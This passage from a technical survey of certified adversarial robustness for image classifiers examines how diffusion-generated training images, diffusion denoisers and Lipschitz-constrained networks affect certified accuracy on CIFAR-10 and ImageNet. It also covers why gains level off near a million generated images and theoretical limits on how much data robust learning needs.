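| 500,000 real images | WRN-28-10 | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| 10 million generated images | ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 64.6% |
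| 10 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 80.4% | 66.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues report an improvement of 7.6 points over a baseline of 58.6%, which comes from stability training on CIFAR-10 alone. They call this baseline RST, for robust stability training, but in the earlier paper RST stands for robust self-training. The improvement over robust self-training with 500,000 extra real images is 2.4 points.

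They also describe the 66.2% as coming from only synthetic samples, meaning that they added no extra real images. Every epoch still included the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used twenty times as many extra images as Carmon and colleagues, so this is not a one-for-one comparison. Still, the smaller network did slightly better with generated images than the larger network did with extra real images, which shows that a large supply of generated images can replace considerable effort to collect and filter real ones.

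Most of the improvement over the baseline is in robustness. Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points and certified accuracy by 7.6, so the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 75% to 82%. The baseline figures match those that Carmon and colleagues published, so part of the 7.6 points may come from differences between the two groups' training procedures. However, Sehwag and colleagues report gains over the baseline at every radius they tested and for both network designs.

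These certificates also cover small ℓ∞ changes. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 0.435, so a certificate at that ℓ2 radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. By this conversion, the 66.2% exceeds the 63.24% that MTL-IBP certified at the same ℓ∞ radius without generated images, although MTL-IBP's guarantee is deterministic. The conversion gives weaker results at 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best networks of Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while SortNet certified 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

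Later research on smoothing has mostly focused on other topics, such as tighter confidence intervals and better denoising. The experiment predates EDM, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat it with a newer generator. It is therefore unknown whether smoothing would benefit from better images or a larger share of them, as Lipschitz-constrained networks did.

### Choosing a generator

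Sehwag and colleagues also asked which generators produce useful training images, and found that FID was a poor guide. They compared DDPM with six generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator trained to fool a second network, the discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. They drew a million images from each generator, adversarially trained a classifier on each set alone, and tested the classifiers on real CIFAR-10 images under attack.

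| Training images | FID | ARC | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

StyleGAN has the best FID but scored eight points below DDPM. DiffBigGAN has a far better FID than WGAN-ALP but scored eleven points below it. Training on the DDPM images alone worked better than training on the real training set, as it did in the later experiments with Lipschitz-constrained networks.

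The ARC column reports a measure that Sehwag and colleagues designed for this purpose. They train a discriminator to separate real from generated images while an attacker may alter every image by up to ε. They then plot its accuracy above 50% against ε and take the area under the curve. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network recognized DDPM images 97% of the time, so ordinary discriminators can easily detect images from almost every generator. With tiny alterations, DDPM images became almost impossible to tell from real ones, while GAN images remained recognizable at larger ε. ARC ranked all seven generators correctly.

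A theorem motivates ARC. Suppose one can pair each generated image with a real image of the same class, and the average distance within pairs is d. If an altered image fools a classifier on one member of a pair, its distance from the other member is greater by at most the distance between the pair. A classifier's average distance to the nearest misclassified image therefore differs by at most d between the generated and the real images. The smallest possible d is hard to calculate from samples, and ARC is a substitute because four times ARC is never more than d. This is only a lower bound on d, so a small ARC does not prove that robustness will transfer. The evidence for ARC is the ranking of these seven generators under adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues did not run the same comparison with smoothing.

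### Diffusion models at classification time

A diffusion model can also help a smoothed classifier without supplying any training images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier to clean each noisy copy. Together the two networks form a base classifier, and the usual certificate applies.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by √α plus noise with variance 1 − α, where α depends on the denoising step. Smoothing produces an unscaled image with noise of variance σ². The two match after scaling by √α if

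σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise level. A σ of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5, and α is 0.8. The method selects the diffusion step with this α, estimates the clean image once, and passes the estimate to the classifier. Running all the remaining steps would give a sharper image but lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the repeated steps destroy information about the original image and fill in details that may belong to another class.

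On CIFAR-10, this method certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25, and fine-tuning the classifier raised this to 79.3%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier learned from. Fine-tuning on denoised images is a kind of training on a diffusion model's output, but each image is a cleaned copy of a real one, so they add much less variety than new images would.

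The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, but the classifier was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-110 trained without outside data and certified only 62.0% at radius 0.25. A ResNet-110 trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser reached 60.0%, a small difference for a test on 500 images. The 79.3% therefore seems to depend mostly on the stronger pretrained classifier, although the vision transformer differs from the ResNet-110 in design as well as training data.

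After denoising each noisy copy of an image, DiffSmooth adds weaker noise to it several times, averages the predictions of a classifier trained for noisy images, and counts the result as one vote. The extra predictions take little time compared with denoising. For one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies, denoising took 553 seconds and a single round of predictions took 11 seconds. With a SmoothAdv classifier and no outside data, DiffSmooth certified 72.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, compared with 66.8% for SmoothAdv without denoising.

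A diffusion classifier uses a class-conditional diffusion model to classify images, without a separate classifier. It adds noise to an image, runs the model once for each class, and chooses the class for which the model removes the noise with the smallest error. Smoothing can certify it like any other base classifier. It uses outside data only if the diffusion model was trained on such data, but the computation grows with the number of classes.

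The table shows where outside data enters the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.25.

| Method | Outside data | Certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, vision transformer, fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k, in the classifier | 79.3% |
| Diffusion denoising, ResNet-110 | none | 62.0% |
| DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv | none | 72.0% |
| DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv | 500,000 unlabelled images, in the classifier | 76.2% |

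### Comparison with deterministic certificates

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compared smoothing with its own deterministic network, CHORD LiResNet, on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the results. Of the smoothing methods, MACER trains the base classifier to maximize the certified radius directly, and DRT trains an ensemble of networks.

| Method | Extra images or pretraining | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
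|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training (Cohen and colleagues) | none | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| MACER | none | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| DRT | none | 70.4% | 60.2% | 50.5% | 39.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 500,000 real images | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | ImageNet-21k | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| CHORD LiResNet | generated images | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

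Diffusion denoising leads CHORD LiResNet by 9.8 points at radius 0.25 and 13.3 points at 0.5, but only 0.4 points at 1.0. Other smoothing methods do better at the largest radius, where DRT leads by 4.7 points. Without outside data, the best smoothing method in the table leads by 1.5 points at 0.25 and 8.0 points at 0.5.

The ranking of the smoothing methods at 0.25 is less certain, because Salman and colleagues' own table gives 80% for SmoothAdv with extra images. That is five points higher than in this comparison and slightly higher than the result for diffusion denoising.

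CHORD LiResNet is the only method in the table that was trained on generated images, so the comparison may understate what smoothing can do without outside data. The smoothed network of Sehwag and colleagues allows a closer comparison. It certified 66.2% at radius 0.435. At the slightly smaller radius of 108/255 ≈ 0.424, CHORD LiResNet certified 53.5%, and the larger LipNeXt of 2026, also trained with generated images, certified 55.8%. Smoothing led by more than ten points, even with the older generator. Part of this lead may reflect a different balance between clean and certified accuracy, since CHORD LiResNet classified 87.0% of unaltered images correctly and the smoothed network 80.4%. The version of CHORD LiResNet in the table that certified 52.2% at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 74.3%, which suggests that a network tuned for radius 0.435 would narrow the gap.

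On ImageNet at radius 1.0, smoothing certified 37% of images with noisy training and 54.3% with diffusion denoising and a pretrained classifier, while LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-constrained network, certified 22.4%. Smoothing needs far more computation than a Lipschitz-constrained network, which gives its prediction and certificate in a single run. The system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so on one graphics card, 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes and the full test set takes about two weeks.

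## Why generated images raise certified accuracy

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains. The best supported is that generated images keep a network from memorizing its training set. Another plausible explanation is that they are easier to learn than real images, but this is hard to separate from the first. The third is that they stop large networks from overfitting, but this effect is too small to account for most of the gain.

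### The generalization gap

A network's generalization gap is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues measured this gap in clean accuracy and compared how much generated images reduced it with how much certified accuracy rose. They describe the correlation as considerable but give no coefficient. When they fitted a separate line to each design, the slopes were similar for LOT, GloroNet and SortNet, but the slope for the ℓ∞-distance network was different. The lines also had different offsets, so the same reduction in the gap went with a larger gain in some designs than in others.

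*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the gap of the network trained on real images alone and called it a good predictor of the gain. That would be more useful in practice, because one can measure this gap before generating any images. But predicting the size of the gain also requires the offset, which takes at least one run with generated images to find for each new design.

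Training length may explain part of the correlation. Longer training lets a network fit the real images more closely, which tends to widen the gap, and it also gives the generated images more time to have an effect. The gap and the benefit from generated images could therefore rise together even if one didn't cause the other.

The SortNet experiments give better evidence, because removing dropout widens the gap directly. These are the results after 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10.

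| SortNet | Gap, real images only | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.16 points | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 12.89 points | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy by 2.3 points when training used only real images, but raised it by 0.4 points with generated images. A 0.4-point difference between single runs could be noise, but after 6,000 epochs the loss was 2.6 points and the gain was 1.1. These results are consistent with dropout and generated images both limiting memorization, so that dropout mainly restricts what the network can learn once generated images are used.

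Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the training steps shrink, has a similar but weaker effect. For LOT, a smoother schedule added an average of 0.7 points with generated images and 0.4 points without them.

The gap between training and test accuracy can shrink even when clean test accuracy falls. Before generated images were added, SortNet without dropout classified 56% of test images correctly, and the gap was about 13 points, so its training accuracy was about 69%. Altstidl and colleagues report that enough generated images mostly eliminate the gap. This network's clean test accuracy fell to 54%, so its training accuracy must have fallen by more than ten points. The network stopped fitting individual training images, and its certified accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

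Theory also supports this explanation. Altstidl and colleagues cite *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) for the result that the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz network converges to its test loss as the dataset grows. The gap should therefore shrink with more data, but the result does not establish how many images a given network needs. Measuring the gap in certified accuracy itself would test the explanation more directly.

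### Easier images and limited capacity

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* explains the gains differently. Lipschitz-constrained networks tend to underfit, meaning they cannot fit even their training set well. According to the paper, they use much of their capacity on hard samples, such as outliers and images very close to a class boundary. Learning these samples does little for robustness because an image near a class boundary cannot have a large certified radius. Generated images are easier on average, so adding them makes hard samples a smaller share of the training data and leaves more capacity for the rest.

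The direct evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images than on real ones. The paper also contrasts certified classifiers with ordinary ones, which can easily fit hard samples and learn from them, and which can lose test accuracy when too many generated images dilute the real ones.

Lai and colleagues give a theoretical argument for limited capacity. They use a margin loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls to 0 as the margin grows from zero to a chosen value τ. For n training images, with probability at least 1 − δ,

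average training loss ≥ test error − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The Rademacher complexity R measures how well the available networks, scored by this loss, can match random labels on the training images. It is at most L/τ times the average length of an image, so a small Lipschitz constant L limits R. If R is small, the training loss cannot fall far below the test error, and the network cannot give every training image a large margin.

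The bound is too loose to show how strong this limit is. An image whose pixel values are all 0.5 has a length of about 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the upper limit on R is about 139. But R can never exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. The inequality is still useful for comparing the two explanations, because moving the terms around gives a standard bound on generalization:

test error ≤ average training loss + 2R + 3·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

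The same low capacity that makes a network underfit also keeps its test error close to its training loss.

Networks can also waste capacity on easy images. Brau and colleagues describe the loss functions as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues tested a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins on every image. It raised the median certified radius to only 0.275, less than their logit annealing loss achieved. Some images received very large radii, which increased the variance from 0.073 to 0.100, compared with 0.080 under logit annealing. Altstidl and colleagues found many test images with radii far beyond the target, both with and without generated images. Adding easy images is therefore unlikely to help much if the network uses the freed capacity to enlarge margins that are already large enough.

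### Separating the two explanations

A network can underfit and memorize at the same time. SortNet without dropout misclassified about 31% of its training images and still had a gap of nearly 13 points between training and test accuracy. Generated images could help with both problems.

The explanations differ on which property of the images matters. The network needs many distinct images if the main problem is memorization, but easy images if the main problem is wasted capacity.

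Two results suggest that the gain isn't only due to generated images being easier to classify. Altstidl and colleagues kept the share of generated images at 70%, and certified accuracy still rose with the size of the generated pool, up to about a million images. Images in a small random pool are just as easy on average as those in a large one, so only the number of distinct images can explain this rise. The second result is that removing the real images from the best mixture in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lowered certified accuracy. If hard real images only wasted capacity, removing them should have raised it. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, which is surprising because the network's main problem is supposed to be underfitting. Another possible reason is that generated images lack some of the variety of real ones.

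A clearer test would vary difficulty and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could generate a large pool of images, remove the mislabelled ones, and rank the rest by how quickly an ordinary classifier learns them. They would then train the same certified network on the easiest million, a random million and the hardest million, with the same number of draws and the same share of real images. If ease matters, the easiest million should give the highest certified accuracy. If only the number of distinct images matters, all three should give about the same accuracy.

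A second test, which needs no diffusion model, would be to remove the hardest fifth of the real training images and train on the remaining 40,000. The easy-sample explanation predicts higher certified accuracy, while the memorization explanation predicts lower accuracy because there are fewer images. Filtering generated images is a partial version of the first test, but it removes both hard images and wrongly labelled ones.

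### Overfitting in larger networks

Robust overfitting occurs when robust test accuracy falls as the model fits the training set more closely or grows larger. Hu and colleagues blame it for the drop in certified accuracy when they enlarged LipNeXt, and they added generated images to fix it. The table shows the results of widening the network.

| Dataset | Generated images | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
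|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 64 → 256 million | 81.5 → 85.0% | 71.2 → 73.2% | 59.2 → 58.8% | 45.9 → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 64 → 256 million | 53.3 → 57.4% | 41.3 → 44.1% | 30.5 → 31.9% | 21.8 → 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | no | 64 → 256 million | 42.5 → 45.5% | 32.0 → 35.0% | 21.8 → 25.9% | 15.2 → 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 256 → 512 million | 88.2 → 92.7% | 79.2 → 81.7% | 68.0 → 68.6% | 54.9 → 55.8% |

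Without generated images, widening the network lowered certified accuracy only on CIFAR-10, and only at the two larger radii. Accuracy did not fall on the harder datasets, perhaps because the wider network is still too limited to overfit them. With generated images, widening the network raised certified accuracy at every radius on CIFAR-10, although this comparison starts from a larger network.

The fall on CIFAR-10 may have occurred because the wider network traded certified accuracy at large radii for clean accuracy, rather than because it overfitted. Such trade-offs are common. For example, AOL, an older network, has a clean accuracy of only 71.6% but certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255. Certified accuracy on the training set would distinguish the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues do not report it. At 108/255, overfitting should raise certified accuracy on the training set while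 lowering it on the test set, whereas a trade-off should lower both.

Even if the wider LipNeXt lost accuracy because of overfitting, that explains only a small part of the gain from generated images. Without generated images, widening the network lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Adding them raised the wider network's accuracy by 11.6 points, to 9.0 points above the narrower network trained without them. Increasing BRONet from 37 to 68 million parameters without generated images slightly raised its certified accuracy at all three radii, yet generated images still improved the larger version by 12.0 points at 108/255.

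Altstidl and colleagues looked for overfitting within each training run and found almost none. The average gap in certified accuracy between the best epoch and the last was always below half a percentage point. Adding more generated images did not consistently shrink this gap, although it does in adversarial training.

This may not conflict with the LipNeXt results. Altstidl and colleagues used a radius of 36/255 in their ℓ2 experiments, and widening LipNeXt also helped at that radius. They also compared epochs within a run, while the LipNeXt figures compare separate networks. A small difference between the best and last epochs does not rule out overfitting, since doubling SortNet's training time on real images lowered its certified accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. If the findings do conflict, model size could explain why, since a 20-layer LOT network has about 18 million parameters and the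 wider LipNeXt has 256 million. Tracking the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 during training would show whether size is the reason.

### Which images gain certificates

Clean and certified accuracy both depend on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, so both rise if generated images increase this margin on most test images.

The results of Lai and colleagues give a rough estimate of this increase. With generated images, CHORD LiResNet certified 66.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 72/255. Without them, it certified 69.8% at 36/255 and 56.3% at 72/255, so by linear interpolation it would have certified 66.1% at about 46/255. Generated images therefore increased the radius at which the network certifies 66.1% of images by about 26/255. The same calculation gives about 27/255 at each of the other two radii. On CIFAR-100, the three estimates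 are 23/255, 26/255 and 29/255.

The radius thus increases by a similar amount on both datasets, but the gains in points differ because they also depend on how many images were just short of the required radius. On CIFAR-100, few images have radii near 108/255, so a similar increase brings fewer images over the threshold.

These estimates are for whole test sets, so they do not show which images changed. Altstidl and colleagues tracked each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for LOT-L at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and for SortNet without dropout at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In this table, "certified" means the certificate covers the radius used for that model, whether or not the prediction is correct.

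| Change when training used generated images | LOT-L | SortNet |
|---|---|---|
| Became correct and certified | 698 | 1,054 |
| of these, already correct before | 573 | 691 |
| of these, wrong before | 125 | 363 |
| No longer correct and certified | 246 | 596 |
| of these, still correct | 221 | 337 |
| of these, now wrong | 25 | 259 |
| Net gain | 452 | 458 |
| Share of correct predictions certified | 83.6% → 84.8% | 65.7% → 75.9% |
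| Wrong but certified | 860 → 667 | 1,267 → 2,073 |

The LOT-L comparison uses a network trained on real images for 200 epochs and one trained with generated images for 600. The difference in training length probably has little effect on the net gain, since longer training on real images did not improve LOT-L. The SortNet totals differ by up to about half a point from the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. Two runs with identical settings would also give different results on some images, so the net changes are more reliable than the separate gains and losses.

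Altstidl and colleagues conclude that LOT-L gained by generalizing better on unaltered images and SortNet by reaching larger certified radii. For LOT-L, they note that clean accuracy rose while the distribution of radii hardly changed. But most of LOT-L's new certificates were for images it had already classified correctly. Among images classified correctly both with and without generated training data, 573 gained a certificate and 221 lost one, a net gain of 352. Images whose predictions changed between right and wrong added only 100.

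Of the 603 images that LOT-L newly classified correctly, only 125 were certified, because most had small radii. Many images that were already classified correctly moved past the certification threshold. The share of correct images with a certificate therefore stayed almost the same, even though radii grew on many individual images. For LOT-L, the same increase in margins led to both better generalization and larger radii.

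SortNet's net gain has almost the same composition as LOT-L's, with 354 from images that both versions classified correctly and 104 from changes between right and wrong. The two models differ mainly in their wrong predictions. SortNet became more stable on both right and wrong predictions, and 806 of its 1,264 additional certificates were for wrong ones. The share of its certified predictions that were correct fell from 74% to 67%, while LOT-L's share rose from 88% to 91%.

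## How much data certified training needs

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by about 5 points with every doubling of the number of real training images, up to the full 50,000. Adding generated images raises accuracy further, but the benefit levels off at about a million. Using ten times as many made almost no difference to the certified networks tested so far, although adversarial training still improves beyond that point. A shortage of data limits certified classifiers, and sampling more images from the same diffusion model only partly makes up for it.

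### Why robustness can require more data

In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an accurate one. In their setting, each of the two classes has a Gaussian distribution. A single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a classifier that withstands ℓ∞ changes of size ε needs on the order of ε²·√d / log d examples, where d is the number of input values.

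Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a case in which the required number of training examples grows exponentially with d. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that for any training-set size n, there is a family of two-class problems on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Yet each problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an accurate classifier is easy to learn.

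Each input in these problems has d values. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a cube. A fixed rule assigns each corner a label, also +1 or −1. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. The family contains one problem for every possible rule.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the last value is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can set that value to zero with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the corner instead. If it rounds the first d − 1 values to ±1 and applies the rule, no change smaller than 1 can cause an error. But the rule has to be learned from the training set, and because the family includes every rule, the labels of the corners in that set give no information about the labels of the other corners.

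For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, n = 50,000, the construction uses d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 = 23 values. The cube then has 2²² = 4,194,304 corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker has erased the last value, the learner can recall the labels of those corners but can only guess the rest, and half of the guesses are wrong on average. The robust error is therefore at least

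½ · (1 − 50,000 / 4,194,304) ≈ 49.4%,

even though a perfect robust classifier exists. Each additional input value doubles the number of corners and with it the number of examples needed.

Exponentially many examples are also sufficient, at least for ℓ∞ changes. Suppose all d input values lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of up to δ. Inputs from different classes must then be at least 2δ apart. Prach and Lampert give each new input the label of its nearest training example. If an example of the same class lies within δ of the input and an attacker moves the input by less than δ/2, that example is still within 1.5δ and every example of another class is more than 1.5δ away, so the label stays the same. They divide the input space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of side δ, so any example in the same box as the input is close enough. With 37 times as many training examples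 as boxes, the chance that a new input falls into a box with no training example is below 1%.

For CIFAR images and a radius of 8/255, this formula gives more than 10^3,700 training images, so it is useless as a practical estimate. The lower bound doesn't transfer to photographs either, because most rules in the family have no pattern and give neighbouring corners unrelated labels, whereas similar photographs usually show the same thing. The theorem does show that a robust classifier can be impossible to learn from a dataset of ordinary size, even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn.

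### Faint but useful signals in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert checked whether CIFAR-10 resembles the cube problem by splitting its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on only some of these components. They measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

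| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the 512th hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components classified 85% of test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network certified 9%, no better than chance, because a small change to an image can erase such a faint signal. CIFAR-10 therefore contains something like the last value in the cube problem. The strongest 16 components resemble the corners, though less drastically. A network can use them to fit the training images, but it generalizes poorly to new ones.

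The bottom row is also direct evidence of a data shortage. With all components, the 1-Lipschitz network certified 93% of training images but only 62% of test images, a gap of 31 points. In a separate experiment without augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network certified nearly all of the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. Such networks can fit 50,000 images robustly given long enough training (3,000 epochs here). This weakens the claim that their main problem is too little capacity to fit the training data, although Prach and Lampert caution that a much larger dataset might still need a larger network.

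They also ruled out the architecture as the main obstacle. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz design to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing only one setting of the loss function. The design could generalize well and could be made robust on the training set, but no setting made it both accurate and robust on test images.

### Certified accuracy and the number of real images

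Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data directly by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained on smaller subsets for proportionally more epochs, so every network received the same amount of training. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of dataset size, by about 5 points per doubling. Training longer on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training continued.

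The straight line is the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, where small subsets leave only a few images per class, certified accuracy started near chance and barely changed at first. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the curve flattened as accuracy approached 100%. A convolutional and a fully connected network had similar curves when trained for long enough, which suggests that the data matter more than the network's design.

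Prach and Lampert offer a simple reason why each doubling of the training set might help by about the same amount. If the prediction for a test image depends only on its k nearest training images, the n-th image added to the training set has about a k/n chance of being among them. Adding up these chances as the set grows from n to 2n images gives about k·ln 2, whatever n is, so each doubling adds about the same number of useful images.

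They also found that the distance to the nearest training image shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), where n is the size of the dataset and D is the effective dimension of the data, which they estimated at about 28. At that dimension, doubling the dataset brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and bringing it ten times closer would take 10²⁸ times as many images. An effective dimension of 28 is far below the 3,072 pixel values, which helps explain why learning from photographs is possible at all, but it still makes progress through data alone very slow.

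### Levelling-off near a million generated images

The figure of 5 points per doubling comes from subsets of real images. Brau and colleagues report it correctly in their 2026 tutorial, but it is easy to misread because it appears in a passage about generated images. Prach and Lampert tested generated data separately, using subsets of a million EDM images from Wang and colleagues. They trained for 3,000 epochs at every dataset size, so larger datasets also meant more computation. The 1-Lipschitz networks kept improving beyond 50,000 images, but with eventually diminishing gains. Prach and Lampert's estimate for randomized smoothing continued to scale well with the amount of data. That estimate uses 1,000 noisy copies per image and omits the confidence bound a real certificate needs, but this should matter little for the trend.

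Altstidl and colleagues went further, to 10 million generated images, and found little improvement beyond one million. The table compares pools of 1 and 10 million for each CIFAR-10 design, averaged over all the network sizes and training lengths they tried. (It leaves out MTL-IBP, whose collapse probably reflects its training schedule.)

| Network | Settings | Average change in certified accuracy, 1 to 10 million | Smallest and largest change |
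|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 9 | +0.17 | −0.03 to +0.36 |
| LOT, original learning-rate schedule | 9 | −0.02 | −0.18 to +0.24 |
| GloroNet | 12 | +0.04 | −0.19 to +0.24 |
| SortNet | 4 | −0.01 | −0.10 to +0.09 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 2 | −0.59 | −0.68 to −0.50 |

Over all 36 settings, the average change is 0.02 points. Ten times as many images is 3.3 doublings, so a gain of 5 points per doubling would have produced a change of about 17 points. A half-point gain could go unnoticed in any single comparison, but if it occurred across the board, it would show in the average of 36. Network size does not matter within this range either, since the largest LOT and GloroNet models gained no more from the larger pool than the smallest ones.

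Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy as improving monotonically with the number of generated samples. The results support this up to about a million samples, but not beyond that. Certified accuracy rose both from 1 to 5 million and from 5 to 10 million in only 4 of the 36 settings, compared with the 6 expected if the order of the three results were random. The tutorial's example of a gain of up to 8 points comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* and compares training with and without generated images, so it does not show how accuracy changes with the number of samples.

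Even the first million generated images helped less than real ones would if the 5-point rule continued to hold. Adding them to 50,000 real images makes the dataset 21 times as large, or 4.4 doublings, so the rule would predict a gain of 22 points. At their longest training times, the largest GloroNet gained 2.8 points from this pool and the largest LOT network gained 4.5. The best mixture in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* gained 8.9 points. These gains amount to between 0.6 and 2 points per doubling.

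In the one comparable case, extra real images also added less than 5 points per doubling. Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 additional images raised a smoothed network's certified accuracy by 5.2 points, or about 1.5 per doubling. Their method and radius differed, and their images came from a broader collection, so this doesn't show that the rule fails for more CIFAR-10 photographs. But it is a reason not to extrapolate the straight line very far.

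### Adversarial training levels off later

Adversarial training gains more from very large pools. Altstidl and colleagues cite results from Gowal and colleagues, whose two networks gained 2.65 and 2.52 points of accuracy under attack when the pool grew from 1 million to 100 million images. The gain is only about 0.4 points per doubling, but at that rate a tenfold increase would add 1.3 points, which would have been clearly visible in the table above.

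Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far the rise would continue. They adversarially trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images from several generators. They then fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

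where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both B and E depend on image quality, as measured by FID. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, the fitted E was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect generator it was 0.48. With good images, the most efficient use of computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

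Bartoldson and colleagues followed these proportions and reached 73.71% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about three points above the previous record of Wang and colleagues. The training run used 500 million samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations. Both *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and the 2026 tutorial cite this plateau, and the tutorial still gives 74% as the best result.

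Adversarial training also levels off, but much later, and at least part of its plateau comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues, helped by GPT-4's answers, classed 727 images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Removing these images raised the human average to 96.46% and the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The study was small, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so the human figures are probably too high.

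The studies of the two kinds of training varied different things, which complicates the comparison. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the network almost every image only once, so in their formula a larger D means both more distinct images and more training. Altstidl and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and changed only the number of distinct images. When they also trained the largest LOT network three times as long, certified accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, whether the pool held 1 million or 10 million images. Certified networks benefit from further training on generated images, but adding distinct images beyond 1 million makes little difference.

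### Do ceilings on certified accuracy explain the levelling-off?

One possible explanation is that certified accuracy is close to the highest value any classifier could reach. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, which Altstidl and colleagues consider consistent with their results.

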